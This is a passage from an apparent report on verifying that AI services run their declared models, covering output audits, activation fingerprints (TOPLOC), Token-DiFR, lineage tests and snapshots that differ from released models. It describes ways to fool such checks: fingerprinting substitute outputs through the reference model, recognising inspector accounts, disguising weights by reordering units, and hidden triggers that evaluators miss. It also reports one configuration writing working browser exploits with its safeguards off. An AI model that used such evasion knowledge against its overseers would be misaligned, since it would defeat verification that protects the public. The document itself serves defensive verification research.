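where ε is the share of requests that the provider diverts, q is the chance that a diverted answer shows a telltale difference, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. With ε at 10 per cent, q at 30 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the result is 100. But q depends on the questions and the model, and two runs of an identical model gave a rate of up to 3 per cent, so the auditor needs more than an occasional odd answer before she accuses anyone.

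Well-chosen questions can raise q considerably. *KBF* (2026) asks for facts at the edge of what the reference model knows, where a substitute is likely to answer differently. The test detected all 155 substitutions its developers tried, though its true miss rate could still be about 2 per cent. It did not reject any service that was running the reference model. Of 28 resellers' services, 7 were inconsistent with the model they advertised, and most of those 7 claimed to offer expensive Claude models.

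Honest providers can fail such tests because they add hidden instructions, called system prompts, to every conversation. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these prompts can distort text enough to cause false accusations. It instead compares the model's choices of software tools, which it reports depend much less on the surrounding instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), another audit of resellers, used the test from Gao and colleagues alongside a separate fingerprinting method. It warned that a pass does not certify faithful service, since the result applies only to the sampled answers.

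### Repeating the calculation

An inspector who has the reference weights can repeat the provider's calculation and compare the results. The results differ even when the provider is honest, because computers round after each step and the order of steps affects the rounding. Rounded to three significant figures at each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Special software can remove the variation when everyone uses the same hardware, but providers rarely do.

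*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, which rounding errors affect least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The inspector runs the finished text through her own copy of the model and checks whether the same large values appear. Computers store these numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and further digits for the precise value. The inspector accepts the answer if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree and the remaining digits are close.

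| Condition | Exponents that disagree, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, even when the hidden instruction only told the model to praise tacos. But the team chose the limits after examining results from the same experiments, so the perfect record is less impressive. The team also concedes that 8-bit and 16-bit calculations are hard to tell apart and that slight retraining may escape detection. A malicious customer might search for prompts that magnify rounding errors and make an honest provider fail.

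Activation fingerprints have a more serious gap for treaty use, because they show only that the reference model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider can generate an answer with one model, run it through the reference model and submit the resulting fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider that wants to save money would gain little from this, since it still has to run the expensive model. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous model would probably accept the extra cost.

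Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. The provider and the inspector agree on the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Most software adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the inspector obtains almost the same totals, and over 98 per cent of the tokens agree. When they disagree, the inspector calculates:

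difference = her highest total − her total for the provider's token

If her preferred token has a total of 8.31 and the provider's has 8.27, the difference of 0.04 could easily come from rounding, but a difference of 3 would be hard to explain that way. Averaging the differences over about 300 tokens distinguished a 4-bit model from the reference almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A version of the method that compares compressed activations detected the 4-bit model within two tokens, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

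Karvonen and colleagues set their limits to reject 1 per cent of honest batches, so they had to decide which batches counted as honest. For one of their three models, a widely used software package produced deviations as large as those from a deliberate reduction in precision. The team left that package out of its main set of honest results for that model. Another inspector might have included it, and the test would then have missed more real changes. The method is also untested on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one.

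These replay methods need the reference weights, which a developer of a secret model will not hand over. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes repeating the calculation inside a sealed environment. Hashes show that nobody has altered the recorded data, and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the full-precision model, runs a version that needs less computation, and proves how far that version's scores differ from the original's. This allows harmless quantization, but every check is still tied to one exact reference.

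It is still difficult to decide how far a result may depart from the reference. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) observes that existing methods do not show how small tolerances at each step combine across a whole model, and that a partial check can miss errors elsewhere in the calculation. Inspectors can reduce that risk by choosing at random what to check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC this way on strangers' computers, rewarding valid work and penalizing invalid work.

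### Testing descent from a base model

A rule may also apply to every model built from a declared one. Hashes cannot show that one model was built from another, because any further training changes them. Gao and colleagues found that even 42 training steps on 1,000 examples changed a model's answers enough for their test to detect the difference more than half the time.

Their distance measure can serve as a weak test of whether one model descends from another, since models from the same family tend to give similar answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies families from one-word answers, because models differ in which answers they give most often when asked for a "random" choice. But similar answers may instead come from similar training data, and successive models from one company can give very different answers, as Gao and colleagues found for some versions of GPT.

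Comparing the weights would be more direct. That retraining experiment used a learning rate of one millionth, so 42 steps would have moved each weight by only about 0.00004. The two sets of weights would remain almost perfectly correlated, unlike those of models trained separately from random starting points. Longer retraining weakens the correlation, and a developer could hide it by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file without affecting the model's answers.

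### Who vouches for the reference?

All these methods assume that the reference is the model the evaluators tested. The evaluators are best placed to confirm this, by hashing the weights in the same sealed session as the tests. A hash that the developer supplies afterwards identifies only the file the developer chose to present.

AI models change during development. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic saves snapshots during training and that outside testers may examine different iterations, including some not trained to avoid harm. Anthropic's own evaluations use the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. An outside tester's results could therefore be sound but describe a model that was never released.

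Sampling from the live service could serve the same purpose as taking a warhead from a deployed missile, because an AI company depends on the model its customers pay for, much as a nuclear-armed state depends on its deployed warheads. The inspector can open ordinary accounts under other names, send prompts at unpredictable times and compare the answers with those of the evaluated model.

The argument is weaker for AI. A warhead on a missile cannot also be a dummy, but a developer can run two models at once and choose which one answers each customer. If it recognises the inspector's account or the style of her questions, she will see only the approved model. She also receives only answers, not the weights, so she has nothing to seal. A developer can also earn its income from a harmless public model while keeping a more dangerous one for internal use. Sampling the service gives good evidence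 of what ordinary customers receive, but it cannot show what else the developer runs.

A reference for an AI model also goes out of date faster than a warhead template. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so the parties can predict when a template will need replacing, but a model changes whenever its developer decides to update it. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with Mythos 5 in between. Inspectors can detect an unannounced update by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones, then require a new evaluation and a new hash.

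Fully evaluating every small update would be expensive, so the parties may want to exempt updates that barely change the model. They should measure that change against the last version that received a full evaluation. If each update only had to resemble the one before, a developer could change the model substantially through a series of small updates, much as a host could alter a warhead template through repeated renewals.

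A perfect match also does not show that the reference is safe. If the evaluators overlooked a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger, every faithful copy has it too and passes the check.

### Same weights, different systems

Even an exact match of weights may be the wrong comparison, because two products could share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted individuals and organisations. Outsiders have only the company's word that the weights are identical, but if they are, both products would have the same hash.

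Fable and Mythos behave very differently on the tasks that matter most to a safety inspector. A probe screens Fable's activations for signs of cyber-related work, and a separate model then examines the suspicious conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic says that Fable therefore performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos, tested with its safeguards off, produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser.

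The result of comparing outputs would depend on the prompts. The outputs should match on ordinary questions, because the same weights answer them in both products, but differ on questions about cyberattacks, because Opus 4.8 answers those for Fable. Both results would be correct, but neither set of questions would test the whole product. Anthropic tested the complete Fable system separately and found that switching to other models made its behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because those models were less well aligned.

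The reverse problem can occur when a fault changes a service without changing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that blocked the most probable tokens for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A weight hash would have matched throughout, but comparing outputs could have revealed the fault.

A reference for a deployed system would therefore have to include the system prompt, the safeguards and any models that take over flagged requests, as well as the weights. Attestation could cover all this software, but every change to a safeguard would change the hash and require new approval. Attestation could not cover the vetting of users. Mythos 5.1 may be acceptable because few people can use it, and an inspector would have to check Anthropic's customer records to confirm that.
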